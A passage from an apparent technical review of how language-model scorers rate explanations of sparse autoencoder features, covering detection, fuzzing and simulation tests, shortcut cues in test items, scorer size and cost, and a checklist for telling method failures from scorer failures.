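| | Paulo and colleagues | van der Ben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini Flash |
| Source of wrongly marked passages | Apparently text where the feature is inactive | Text where the feature is active |
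| Worked examples in the fuzzing prompt | Several | None in the published prompt |
| Passages per call | 5 | Apparently all of them |
| Activating passages tested | 100, from ten levels of activation | Apparently 10, from the strongest |
| Passages shown to the explainer | 40 | 10 |
| Features active per token | Fewer than 60 | 160 in the main SAEs |

The most likely explanation is where the wrongly marked passages come from. Paulo and colleagues test non-activating passages as well as activating ones. For the web address feature, they note that the scorer sees either marked links or marked text that isn't a link. A scorer can reject many such passages from their content alone, as it would in detection.

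The correlations between detection and fuzzing scores fit this account. In 2024, when the wrong marks were in activating text, EleutherAI found no correlation between the two for explanations based on randomly sampled passages. In the later paper, the rank correlation was 0.73. The scorers were similar, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, so a change in the test seems a more likely cause than an improvement in the scorer. But the paper doesn't describe exactly how the team marked the non-activating passages, and the prompts may have changed too.

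The prompt may also explain some of the gap. EleutherAI suggested that more worked examples might help with wrongly marked passages, and van der Ben and colleagues' published prompt has none. Their scorer also seems to have judged longer lists of passages. They report 3,975 language-model calls for 159 Apertus features and five draws, which is exactly five calls per feature in each draw. Those five could be one call for the explanation and one for each of the four tests. If so, Gemini Flash had to judge about 20 marked passages in a single reply, which makes it easier to lose track of individual marks.

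Differences in the SAEs and explanations probably matter less. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, showing the explainer 10 passages instead of 40 lowered the median fuzzing score by 0.03. In the earlier comparison with transcoders, the fuzzing score for Pythia-160M fell from 0.746 to 0.718 when the number of active features per token doubled from 32 to 64. Extending that trend to 160 active features gives about 0.68, and subtracting 0.03 for the fewer passages gives 0.65. This rough extrapolation is still well above the scores of about 0.55 on the same subject model. Testing on the strongest activations should, if anything, have made the task easier.

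Gemini Flash may also be worse at fuzzing than Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini Flash's detection scores show that it can apply explanations, but not that it can check individual tokens. Separating the scorer's effect from the test's would require giving both models the same explanations and marked passages.

It is also not entirely clear what the scorer had to do. In their prompt, Van der Ben and colleagues ask about tokens between markers, but when they describe the test they mention masked tokens, which the scorer wouldn't see. If the code did hide the tokens, near-chance scores would be much less surprising.

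### When confidence scores don't help

Some scorers that always answer "yes" still give "yes" a higher probability on activating passages than on others. Suppose a scorer's probability for "yes" is 0.95 on every activating passage and 0.85 on every other passage. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts everything, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, but its AUROC is 1. Using the token probabilities as scores, or raising the cut-off to 0.9, would solve the problem.

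An example from another task shows that this doesn't always work. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested ways to detect when an AI agent has failed at a customer-service task without any visible error. One was to have Mistral-Small-24B read the transcript and rate from 0 to 100 how likely the agent was to have failed. Of 660 runs, 596 had failed and 64 had succeeded. The judge's ratings were:

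| | Rated 100 | Rated 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 576 | 20 |
| Successful runs | 64 | 0 |

The judge flagged every successful run as a failure, but its accuracy is still 87% because most runs did fail. Its AUROC is 0.483, or half of 576/596, because the 576 failed runs it rated 100 tie with every successful run, and the 20 it rated 0 rank below all of them.

Naagarajan and Streif then asked the judge a yes/no question and used its probabilities for the two answers instead of the text it wrote. This gave 642 distinct values, so the ratings were no longer saturated. But AUROC was 0.433, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.358 to 0.501. On average, the judge gave successful runs a slightly higher probability of failure (0.955) than failed runs (0.937).

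Naagarajan and Streif argue that the transcript doesn't contain the answer. Whether a run succeeds depends on the final state of a database, and a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one. Transcripts do carry some information, since counting the steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.716, but the judge's scores didn't reflect such differences. The result covers one judge with one prompt for each way of scoring. They cite a similar study in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded 0.65.

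Some SAE features may pose the same problem for detection. EleutherAI describes one that is active on unrelated function words and punctuation, and that makes the subject model more likely to produce words such as "she" and "her". Even with a correct explanation, the scorer would have to predict from the preceding text whether the subject model was about to favour a gendered pronoun. If it can't, its confidence will be no more informative than its written answers.

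## Can a scorer do well without reading the explanation?

A scorer can score well above chance without understanding the explanation, because pipelines build activating and non-activating test items in different ways, and the differences can reveal which items are which. A scorer that detects these differences can do well with any explanation, or with none.

To measure how well a scorer can do without reading the explanation, Chen used rules based only on the positions of an item's tokens, which tokens are marked, and which passage the tokens belong to. The rules use neither the explanation nor the words of the passage.

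### The token in the middle

Neuronpedia is a public website that stores explanations of SAE features and their scores. Chen took 1,001 fuzzing runs from the site for 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B each did 500 of the runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did one.

Each run has 20 activating items and 5 non-activating ones. An activating item is a window of 17 tokens cut around the feature's strongest activation. In 91.3% of these items, the peak is on the ninth token, in the middle of the window. The pipeline marks the tokens with strong activations, so it nearly always marks the middle one. In the non-activating items, the pipeline marks random positions, but it uses the same random seed every time, so it marks the same positions repeatedly, and these almost never include the middle.

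A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark got a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, which had the explanations, averaged 0.838. The rule did better than Llama on 437 runs and worse on 23.

This comparison is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code the site had used. A wrong guess would change the positions of the marks in the non-activating items. With those marks placed uniformly at random, the rule's score falls to 0.880. That is still above 0.838 on average, but the rule beats the stored scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs.

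The number of marks is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the seed. Non-activating items have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9, and a rule that uses only the number of marks scores 0.969. In activating items, the code that Chen examined marks only tokens with at least 0.3 of the window's maximum activation. But it counts every token with any activation to set the number of marks in a non-activating item. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, however, non-activating passages have random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as activating ones.

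### How much the marks can give away

Chen also derives an upper limit for any rule that reads only the marks. Let $P_+(m)$ be the share of activating items with the pattern of marks $m$, and $P_-(m)$ the share of non-activating items with that pattern. The total variation distance measures how much the two distributions differ:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_m \left|P_+(m) - P_-(m)\right|$$

It is 0 if the two kinds of item have the same distribution of marks, and 1 if they never share a pattern. The limit is

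$$\text{BA} \le \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{TV}\right)$$

The best rule reaches this limit by answering "yes" to every pattern that is more common among activating items. Suppose that non-activating items always have four marks, while activating items have one mark in 50% of cases, two in 40% and four in 10%. The distance is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9)/2, or 0.9, so the best possible score is 0.95. The best rule here answers "no" to every item with four marks, which is correct for all the non-activating items and 90% of the activating ones.

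If activating and non-activating items have the same distribution of marks, every rule that uses only the marks scores exactly 0.5 on average. One way to match the distributions is to give each non-activating item the mark positions of a randomly chosen activating item for the same feature. Chen proposed this fix but did not build or score any items with it.

### Cues in other pipelines

The giveaway takes a different form in each pipeline. The scores below are balanced accuracies, except in the last row, which gives correlations.

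| Test items | Explanation-free rule | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | The middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | The number of marks differs from that of non-activating items | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Current delphi, default setting | The 25th token has no mark | 0.978 | – |
| OpenAI's neurons | Only the first five texts are active | 0.227 | 0.160 |

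The Gemma result covers only 27 runs on 12 features. These runs use 127-token windows in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the rule about the middle token scores just 0.552, but the other cue is still present.

Delphi's default windows aren't centred on the peak either. But the code always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating item, and only 4.3% of activating items have a mark there. Paulo and colleagues used older code that may not have had this cue. In any case, their control with random explanations shows that their scorer didn't rely on the marks alone.

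Chen also found that the current version of delphi draws the explainer's examples and the test items with the same seed. For each feature, the explainer has already seen 10 of the 50 activating test items, which can inflate scores.

SAEBench also cuts its windows around the peak, but it uses detection and shows the passages without marks, so a rule based only on the marks would have no input.

### Did the language models use the cues?

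The scorers on Neuronpedia scored well below the middle-token rule, so they can't have been following it consistently. The best evidence is how they judged items that the rule gets wrong. In the first 50 features of the same SAE, Chen found 16 such items for each of three scorers. Eleven were activating items with no mark in the middle, and five were non-activating items with a mark there. The scorers accepted nine, nine and ten of the eleven activating items, and all three rejected all five non-activating items.

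These answers show no sign that the scorers used the middle token, although 16 items are too few to rule it out. The evidence is less clear on whether they used the number of marks. The three scorers tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have noticed the extra marks, or some features may respond so sharply to one thing that they are easy to explain and also produce few marks.

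A shuffled-explanation control tests the scorer more directly, since a scorer that relies only on cues should do equally well with shuffled explanations. Chen ran this control mainly on Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev was released in early access in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). On detection with Neuronpedia's passages, its balanced accuracy was 0.803 with the right explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones.

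If a scorer drops to chance when the explanations are shuffled, it uses the explanation, but some of its score may still come from cues. For example, a simulator could check only whether the explanation fits the passage and, if it does, predict activity on the middle token. It would score near 0 with shuffled explanations, because it would mostly predict no activity. With the correct explanations, it would score well on windows centred on the active token without identifying which token the explanation describes. An experimenter therefore has to remove the position cue as well to measure how much of the score comes from the explanation.

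### Natural text without the position cue

Chen first tried joining four of Neuronpedia's snippets into a longer passage. This only moved the cue to the middle of each snippet, where the activations peaked. A rule that predicted activity at those four midpoints correlated with the true activations at 0.496, compared with 0.476 for Jev.

In a second attempt, which worked better, Chen ran GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and cut out ten 64-token windows for each of 49 features. Five contained an activation at a randomly chosen position, and five were random text. The runs needed the token that marks the beginning of a text. Without it, GPT-2 produces abnormally large activations on the first real token, and the SAE's output hardly resembles the values Neuronpedia publishes.

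The mean simulation scores on these windows were:

| Predictor | Right explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Predicting activity at the same position for every feature scores at most 0.015, so position is no longer a useful cue. Both models score much higher with the right explanation and fall almost to 0 with the wrong one, which shows that they use the explanation.

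The result for the 8B model needs some caution. Chen also used the true activations to choose the best fixed position separately for each feature. This baseline scored 0.171, and Llama beat it on only 25 of the 49 features. Using the true activations makes the comparison unfair to Llama, but it shows how well a meaningless pattern can fit when there are only ten windows per feature.

#### Right texts or right tokens?

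A simulation score can also come from knowing which texts are active without knowing which tokens are. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

$$r = \underbrace{r_w\sqrt{(1-g)(1-\hat g)}}_{\text{within texts}} + \underbrace{r_b\sqrt{g\,\hat g}}_{\text{between texts}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the averages. $g$ is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between texts, and $\hat g$ is the same share for the predictions. On the natural windows, the within-text part contributes 0.285 to Jev's score and the between-text part contributes 0.045, so most of the score comes from finding the right tokens within a text.

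OpenAI's published neuron data from 2023 list each neuron's five most activating texts first and the random ones afterwards. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts scores 0.227, well above GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 never saw this order, so it couldn't have used it. But the result shows that any cue that separates active texts from inactive ones can raise a simulator's score considerably, even if the simulator can't tell which words matter.

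This affects comparisons between scorers. With the same explanations and texts, Jev scored 0.197 on these neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead comes from differences between texts. By rank correlation, Jev has no lead (0.074, against 0.083 for GPT-4). Jev is therefore better than GPT-4 mainly at recognising active texts, and only slightly better at picking out the active tokens within them.

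### Do the cues change which features score best?

If a cue raised every feature's score equally, it wouldn't affect comparisons between features. Chen tested this by comparing Jev's scores for the 49 features on Neuronpedia's snippets with its scores on the natural windows. The mean fell from 0.478 to 0.331, and 44 features scored lower. But the natural windows are also longer and include a larger share of random text, so the cue may not account for the whole drop.

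The snippet and natural-window scores ranked the features fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen had decided in advance to report harm only if the snippet scores matched the middle-token rule's ranking more closely than the natural-window ranking. Their rank correlation with the rule was 0.51, so the test did not show that the cue reorders features.

The test also doesn't show that published rankings are reliable. It covers one scorer and one SAE, and it isn't very sensitive. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings that mixed the cue with the natural-window scores, it detected harm only when the cue's weight reached about 0.6. The test would have missed a smaller distortion, which could still matter when two methods have similar scores.

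Chen also checked whether the cue changes which of several explanations of a feature scores best. The best-scoring explanation differed between the two sets of passages for 13 of the 49 features. It differed about as often between two halves of the same set, so ten windows per feature were too few to show whether the cue had an effect.

### Training on data with cues

Cues are a greater risk when someone trains a scorer, because training reinforces whatever predicts the answer. Chen trained a small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters to predict which tokens activate a feature, using Neuronpedia's snippets for 360 features. On snippets for 100 new features, the encoder reached a correlation of 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without them.

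The encoder could therefore achieve most of its performance without the explanation. Some of the 0.438 may not come from the position cue, because this version still reads the text and could have learned which kinds of words tend to activate features. On the natural windows, the version trained with explanations scored 0.193, a loss of 63%. Jev lost 31% on the same change of data, so the encoder seems to have depended much more on how the snippets were built.

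Retraining the fully trained encoder without explanations showed how little they had added. Simpler checks would have missed this. When Chen gave the encoder a blank explanation, it kept only 12% of its score, as if it relied almost entirely on the explanation. But it had never seen a blank explanation in training and probably couldn't handle one. With shuffled explanations, which at least look like its training data, it kept 31%.

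### When the scorer already knows the answer

A scorer can also skip the explanation when its own knowledge is enough. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studies a related test, in which a language model is given explanations of a text classifier and must predict the classifier's outputs. The classifier might guess a person's profession from a short biography.

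The classifier mislabeled half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the true label would agree with it only 50% of the time. Given only the task description and class names, without explanations or examples, the language model agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. On those datasets, it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same texts mislead both.

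Explanations added little to what the scorer could do without them. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" with dental terms, while another gave words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the "dentist" class. Both methods had a mean score of 0.712.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" created a new shortcut, which was to name the hidden class in the explanation. Poché and colleagues tested "explanations" that did only this, and these scored higher than every real method. The experiments used models with at most 15 billion parameters and without reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of the explanations.

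A scorer is less likely to use this shortcut in detection, because an SAE feature has no familiar label to guess. But the activating passages in a batch often have something in common, so a capable scorer could pick them out by their similarity without using the explanation. Shuffling the explanations would reveal this too, because the passages would still be similar and the scorer could still do well.

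### Good scores for trivial features

Even a scorer that reads every explanation correctly can give high scores to features that reveal nothing about what the subject model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) compares SAEs trained on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features per SAE and scored them, mainly by fuzzing.

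Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on randomised models, and in many settings these scored about as well as SAEs for trained models. The gap narrowed as model size increased, and on the 6.9B model the results overlapped. Paulo and colleagues ran a different test, using an untrained SAE on a trained model, and found that its features scored barely above random explanations.

A model with random weights can produce features that are easy to explain. Each word enters the model as the same vector every time, and random layers preserve enough of that pattern for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find it. One feature from an untrained model responds to the word "papers", and another responds to "trainers". "The word 'papers'" is a correct explanation of the first feature, so a good scorer should give it a high score.

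Heap and colleagues also ran a trained model in which they replaced every occurrence of each word with a new random vector. The features then had nothing consistent to respond to, and their scores fell to near chance. The scores should have stayed high if Llama had been getting them from the marks. Llama therefore seems to have used the explanations, and to have found real but trivial patterns in the random models.

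To measure how trivial a feature is, the team looked at how its activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $v$ in the feature's top examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In random models, features with higher entropy tended to get worse scores. Trained models also had some features with both high entropy and high scores, which suggests that these features respond to an idea that many words can express. This difference isn't visible in the average score. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average isn't evidence that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, but they don't rule out that SAEs do.

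*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used a trained subject model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, the direction each feature writes to had to stay close to its random starting point. With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, this SAE had a mean detection accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal one.

That result is less striking than it sounds, because each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees and the encoder, which decides what text activates a feature, could learn freely. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. So the score fell when the encoder was random, but barely changed when the features' directions were constrained.

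Shuffling explanations can't expose trivial features, because the explanation of the "papers" feature predicts it better than another explanation would. A stronger scorer doesn't help, and might give such features higher scores. Finding them requires a comparison with a random model or a separate measure such as entropy.

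## Can a small model be made a good enough scorer?

The main reason to use a small scorer is cost. The table shows Paulo and colleagues' estimates for testing each feature on 100 passages. Token counts are per feature, and prices are for 100,000 features. "Repeated" counts the input tokens that are the same in every call.

| Test | Input tokens | Repeated | Output tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
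|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 11,900 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 14,200 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 87,500 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | 451,000 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

These are 2024 prices, so the token counts will stay useful for longer. Anyone using similar prompts can multiply them by current prices. The estimates ignore any discount for repeated text. If repeated tokens were free, simulating all tokens at once would require paying for about 3.4 times as many input tokens as detection, instead of 6.2 times.

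Paulo and colleagues use 200 passages per feature in their own experiments, which doubles the cost. At the 2024 prices, running detection on all 262,000 features of their largest SAE would cost about $3,100 with Llama and $29,000 with Claude. But a comparison of two SAEs may need only 500 features from each, and scoring all 1,000 with Claude would cost about $110. Small scorers are therefore most useful for scoring every feature, or for choosing among many candidate explanations of each one.

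### Choosing an easier test

Detection takes much less compute than simulation and, according to EleutherAI, is closer to what language models normally do. But the 8B and 70B results above don't show that a small scorer is at less of a disadvantage on detection than on simulation.

An easier test can also miss faults in an explanation. In detection, the scorer doesn't have to find the active token, and the non-activating passages are usually random. For the feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" would score almost as well as the correct one, because few random passages contain "stop". Adding passages with "stop" in other contexts would fix this, but using a better scorer wouldn't.

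Agreement with human judgment is another reason to prefer one test over another. For the 81 explanations mentioned earlier, people used a four-point scale that ran from "not related to the text" to a full description of the tokens' activation, and rated each explanation against at least five passages. With the two remaining tests included, the rank correlations were:

| Test | Correlation with human ratings |
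|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With 81 explanations, the 95% confidence interval for detection runs from about 0.43 to 0.72, so fuzzing's lead over detection could be due to chance. The top rating also refers to tokens, which may favour fuzzing. The language-model scorer had 70 billion parameters, and a smaller one might agree less with people.

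Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection was the most stable of their four tests, and they advise against relying on fuzzing alone. Their fuzzing test was unusually hard, but a small scorer is also likely to struggle with a hard test. Detection is therefore the safer first choice for a small model, preferably with some non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones.

### Fine-tuning a simulator

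A prompted simulator must be capable enough to learn the task from instructions, and it needs a long prompt. Fine-tuning can avoid both requirements. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict an activation level from 0 to 10 for every token in a text, given an explanation. The fine-tuned model needs no worked examples and makes all its predictions in one pass.

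Ideally, the training data would pair each neuron with an accurate explanation, but writing these by hand is expensive. Choi and colleagues therefore trained the simulator in two rounds. They had a language model propose several explanations for each of about 2,100 neurons and trained a first simulator on randomly chosen ones. They then used that simulator to pick the best explanation for each of 2,000 new neurons, and trained a second simulator on those explanations.

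They compared the second simulator with a prompted Llama 3.1 70B on explanations of 100 neurons. The table gives the mean simulation scores and the number of neurons for which the machine-written explanation scored higher than the human one.

| Simulator | Machine-written | Human-written | Machine wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 |
| Prompted 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 |

The 8B simulator gives higher scores than the 70B simulator and shows a larger gap between the two kinds of explanation. The 70B simulator's scores are about 62% of the 8B simulator's for both kinds, a pattern the attenuation formula predicts when one simulator is less reliable than the other.

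The comparison favours the 8B model because Choi and colleagues trained it on similar texts and explanations, used it to select the explanations they tested, and didn't try to improve the 70B model's prompt. The machine explainer had 25 attempts per neuron while the human averaged three, so their scores don't show which explains neurons better.

A fine-tuned simulator can also get high scores for the wrong reasons. Choi and colleagues warn that it may learn links between explanations and activations that people wouldn't recognise, and so reward explanations that are less clear to people. They suggest training it on the activations a person would predict from the explanation. Retraining the simulator without explanations is also a useful check, since Chen's small encoder kept 83% of its score in that test.

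A small simulator can be much cheaper to run than a large one. Choi and colleagues spent $5,174 on simulation for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, with 25 explanations for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones. That is about $23 per 100,000 explanations, each tested on 25 texts. At Paulo and colleagues' price, a prompted 70B simulator would cost about $900 for the same amount of testing, or about 40 times as much. The comparison is rough because the first figure is for GPU rental and the second is an API price, and neither includes training.

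Choi and colleagues trained and tested their simulator on neurons, so it may do worse on SAE features. It also uses the subject model's tokenization, so a different subject model might need a new simulator. Transluce, which published the work, has released another 8B simulator for scoring explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's features, but the model's page gives no accuracy figures.

### Comparing texts by similarity

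Embedding scoring only measures how similar an explanation is to each passage, so there are no replies to parse. Paulo and colleagues estimate that it uses about 4,000 input tokens per feature and costs about $50 for 100,000 features at 2024 prices.

Embedding scoring seems to be limited mainly by what it measures rather than by model size, since a 7B embedding model did about as well as one with 400 million parameters. One feature responds to words such as "plus" that join or add things. Its explanation scored 0.73 on simulation but only 0.43 on embedding, because sentences that contain "plus" can be about anything. Another explanation, about words for movement and progression, scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation, because it matched the general content of the passages but the simulator picked the wrong tokens.

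Embedding scores have a correlation of 0.32 with human ratings, which limits their usefulness for selecting explanations. If scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, the top tenth of explanations by embedding score would be rated about 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for the top tenth by fuzzing score. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to try out changes quickly, or to separate the worst explanations from the rest.

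*DECODE* (2026) combines embedding scores with tests that use Llama as the scorer, including detection. It scores over 49,000 explanations, three for each of 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B.

### Choosing among fixed answers

Typed decision models, such as the Jev model that Chen tested, return probabilities for a list of permitted answers, so they can't break the format and don't need constrained decoding. Detection needs only two answers. For simulation, the permitted answers can be activation levels $\ell$, and the prediction for a token is their average, weighted by probability:

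$$\hat{a} = \sum_\ell \ell\, p(\ell)$$

Jev's scores fell to about chance when the explanations were shuffled, so this kind of model can use an explanation. But Chen cites a 2026 study that found typed decision models cheaper and less accurate than frontier language models at annotation. Another study Chen cites found that such a model can choose an answer based on its name instead of its definition. In detection, the two answers are the same for every feature, so this fault might appear as a general preference for "yes" or "no", which a confusion table would reveal. Researchers who don't want to depend on a commercial model can use an open implementation called Laya.

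### How large do judges need to be in other tasks?

Studies of small judge models in other tasks differ on the size needed. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, about 4 billion parameters were enough. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, gave the right one-word verdict 88.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the best 14B model.

But Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, so the judges often only had to check whether two answers matched. The top models were 92–97% accurate on mathematics but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Detection is probably more like HellaSwag, because the scorer has to decide whether a passage fits a loosely worded explanation.

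In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) studied judges whose task was closer to detection. Most had to apply a written criterion to a text, such as whether it could cause harm or contained personal information. Biskupski and Kleber started with 37 models and dropped those that couldn't reliably return a simple structured answer. They then required an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of at least 0.85 from small models and over 0.9 from larger ones.

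Biskupski and Kleber found high agreement with human labels for GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters, and a few smaller ones such as Qwen2.5 14B. Qwen2.5 7B was the only model with 8 billion parameters or fewer to meet their threshold. The test was strict because they averaged each model's results over five prompts, so a model that did well with only one of them could fail. The human labels came from a single person.

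Even the same models performed differently in the two studies. Phi-4-mini did very well in Laddha and colleagues' study but failed Biskupski and Kleber's test. Qwen2.5 7B, the only small model to pass Biskupski and Kleber's test, was only 77.5% accurate in Laddha and colleagues' one-word test. The model size that is enough for another task is therefore a poor guide to the size needed for SAE scoring.

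A good yes/no judge may be poor at giving grades. Among Laddha and colleagues' judges, Phi-4 was the best at yes/no verdicts but came ninth at rating conversations from 1 to 5, where its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.21 with those of much larger models. A version of Phi-4 trained to reason came first, with 0.57. So a model that works for detection may not work for simulation. Combining small models may not help much, since letting three of the best judges vote added only 0.06 percentage points of accuracy.

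### Doing without the explanation

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test features with an intruder task that needs no written explanation. A person or a language model sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. Some tokens are marked in all five. Guessing gives 20% accuracy. Because the task uses no explanation, a badly written one can't affect the result, but the task also can't compare explainers or produce a label for the feature.

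People were right 65% of the time on 56 features from SAEs for a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. Paulo and Belrose then measured how closely each language model's accuracy on the 56 features followed the human results and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Model | Correlation with people | Correlation with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.91 |
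| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 1 |

The intruder test still needs a capable model, because the model has to identify what the four passages share and then pick out the one that doesn't fit. Llama 8B was right only 27% of the time, not far above guessing, but its scores had a 0.64 correlation with people's, so they partly reflected which features were easier. Each model answered 100 questions per feature, which makes even small differences between features measurable, so a scorer close to chance can still rank features usefully if the test is long enough.

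If each question uses as many tokens as a five-passage detection call, 100 questions need about 85,000 input tokens per feature. This is five times as many as detection on 100 passages, although the questions don't require a written explanation of the feature.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that needs much less compute. It uses a 22-million-parameter embedding model to check whether a feature's activating passages are more similar to each other than to non-activating ones. The scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human intruder accuracy, about the same as detection with written explanations (0.50) but lower than fuzzing (0.69). However, the embedding model's AUROC was close to 0.5 except on the strongest activations, where it reached 0.64 to 0.70. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the model gives too little weight to the active tokens and doesn't interpret the marks around them correctly.

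### Cheap scores for every feature, strong scores for a sample

A team can also combine a small scorer with a strong one. The small model scores all $N$ features, the strong model rescores $n$ of them chosen at random, and the team fits a curve that predicts the strong model's score from the small model's. EleutherAI suggested this calibration curve in 2024 but did not fit it.

If the curve is a straight line with slope $b$, the estimated average strong score over all features is

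$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y}_n + b\,(\bar{x}_N - \bar{x}_n)$$

Here $\bar{y}_n$ is the strong model's average score on the sample, and $\bar{x}_n$ and $\bar{x}_N$ are the small model's average scores on the sample and on all features. The second term corrects the estimate if the randomly sampled features happen to be easier than average.

When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the variance of this estimate is about $1-\rho^2$ times the variance from the strong scores alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scorers. The intruder results suggest that, with Claude as the strong scorer, plausible values of $\rho$ are 0.65 for Llama 8B and 0.88 for Llama 70B. At those values, adding Llama 8B's scores reduces the variance as much as collecting about 1.7 times as many Claude scores would, and adding Llama 70B's scores is equivalent to collecting about 4.4 times as many.

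A team that only needs the average would usually do better to buy more scores from a strong model. At 2024 prices, detection with Claude on 500 features and 100 passages cost about $28. Scoring 4.4 times as many features would cost about $120, while scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost $588.

The two-stage design makes more sense when every feature needs a score, but even then individual scores stay uncertain. After calibration, the typical error in predicting a feature's strong score is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the spread of strong scores across features. That is 76% of the spread with Llama 8B and 47% with Llama 70B. A team that wants the best features should therefore have the strong model rescore the most promising ones as well as the random sample. It should fit the curve only to the random sample, because features selected for high scores from the weaker model often got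 those scores partly by chance.

Comparing explanation methods requires a separate curve for each method, fitted to a random sample of its explanations. In the earlier example, the weak scorer gave keyword lists 0.68 and longer explanations 0.62, while a perfect reader would give them 0.80 and 0.90. A curve fitted only to keyword lists would convert the 0.62 to 0.70, so the better method would still appear worse. Scoring a sample of the longer explanations with a strong model would reveal the error.

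## How can one tell a method failure from a scorer failure?

When a method scores low, a team should run the less expensive checks first and fix whatever each one finds before moving on to the next. Rescoring everything with a strong model should come later because it is expensive and can mislead. If the code matches answers to the wrong passages, for example, the strong model will also score 0.5, and a good method will still look bad.

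| Step | What it can rule out | Stop the comparison if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count missing answers | Format failure | The share of missing answers is larger than the gap between methods |
| 2. Inspect the confusion table | A scorer that answers nearly everything the same way | The "yes" share is under 10% or over 90% on most features |
| 3. Score known-answer features | A scorer or pipeline that can't do the task | Their average is below 0.75 |
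| 4. Shuffle the explanations | A scorer that ignores the explanation | Shuffled explanations score clearly above 0.5, or about as well as the right ones |
| 5. Run the best explanation-free rule | Test items that give away the answer | The rule does as well as the scorer |
| 6. Rescore a random sample with a stronger scorer | A scorer too weak for these explanations | The order of the methods changes |
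| 7. Have people judge disagreements | Mistakes by the stronger scorer | People don't clearly side with the stronger scorer |

The limits in the last column are rules of thumb for balanced accuracy on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages.

#### 1. Missing answers

Suppose that one method scores 0.03 higher than another on the readable answers, and that both have the same share of missing answers. In the worst case, every missing answer would have been wrong for the higher-scoring method and right for the other. Even then, the higher-scoring method stays ahead if fewer than 2.9% of the answers are missing (0.03/1.03). Missing answers need to be counted separately for each method, because one method's explanations may cause more of them.

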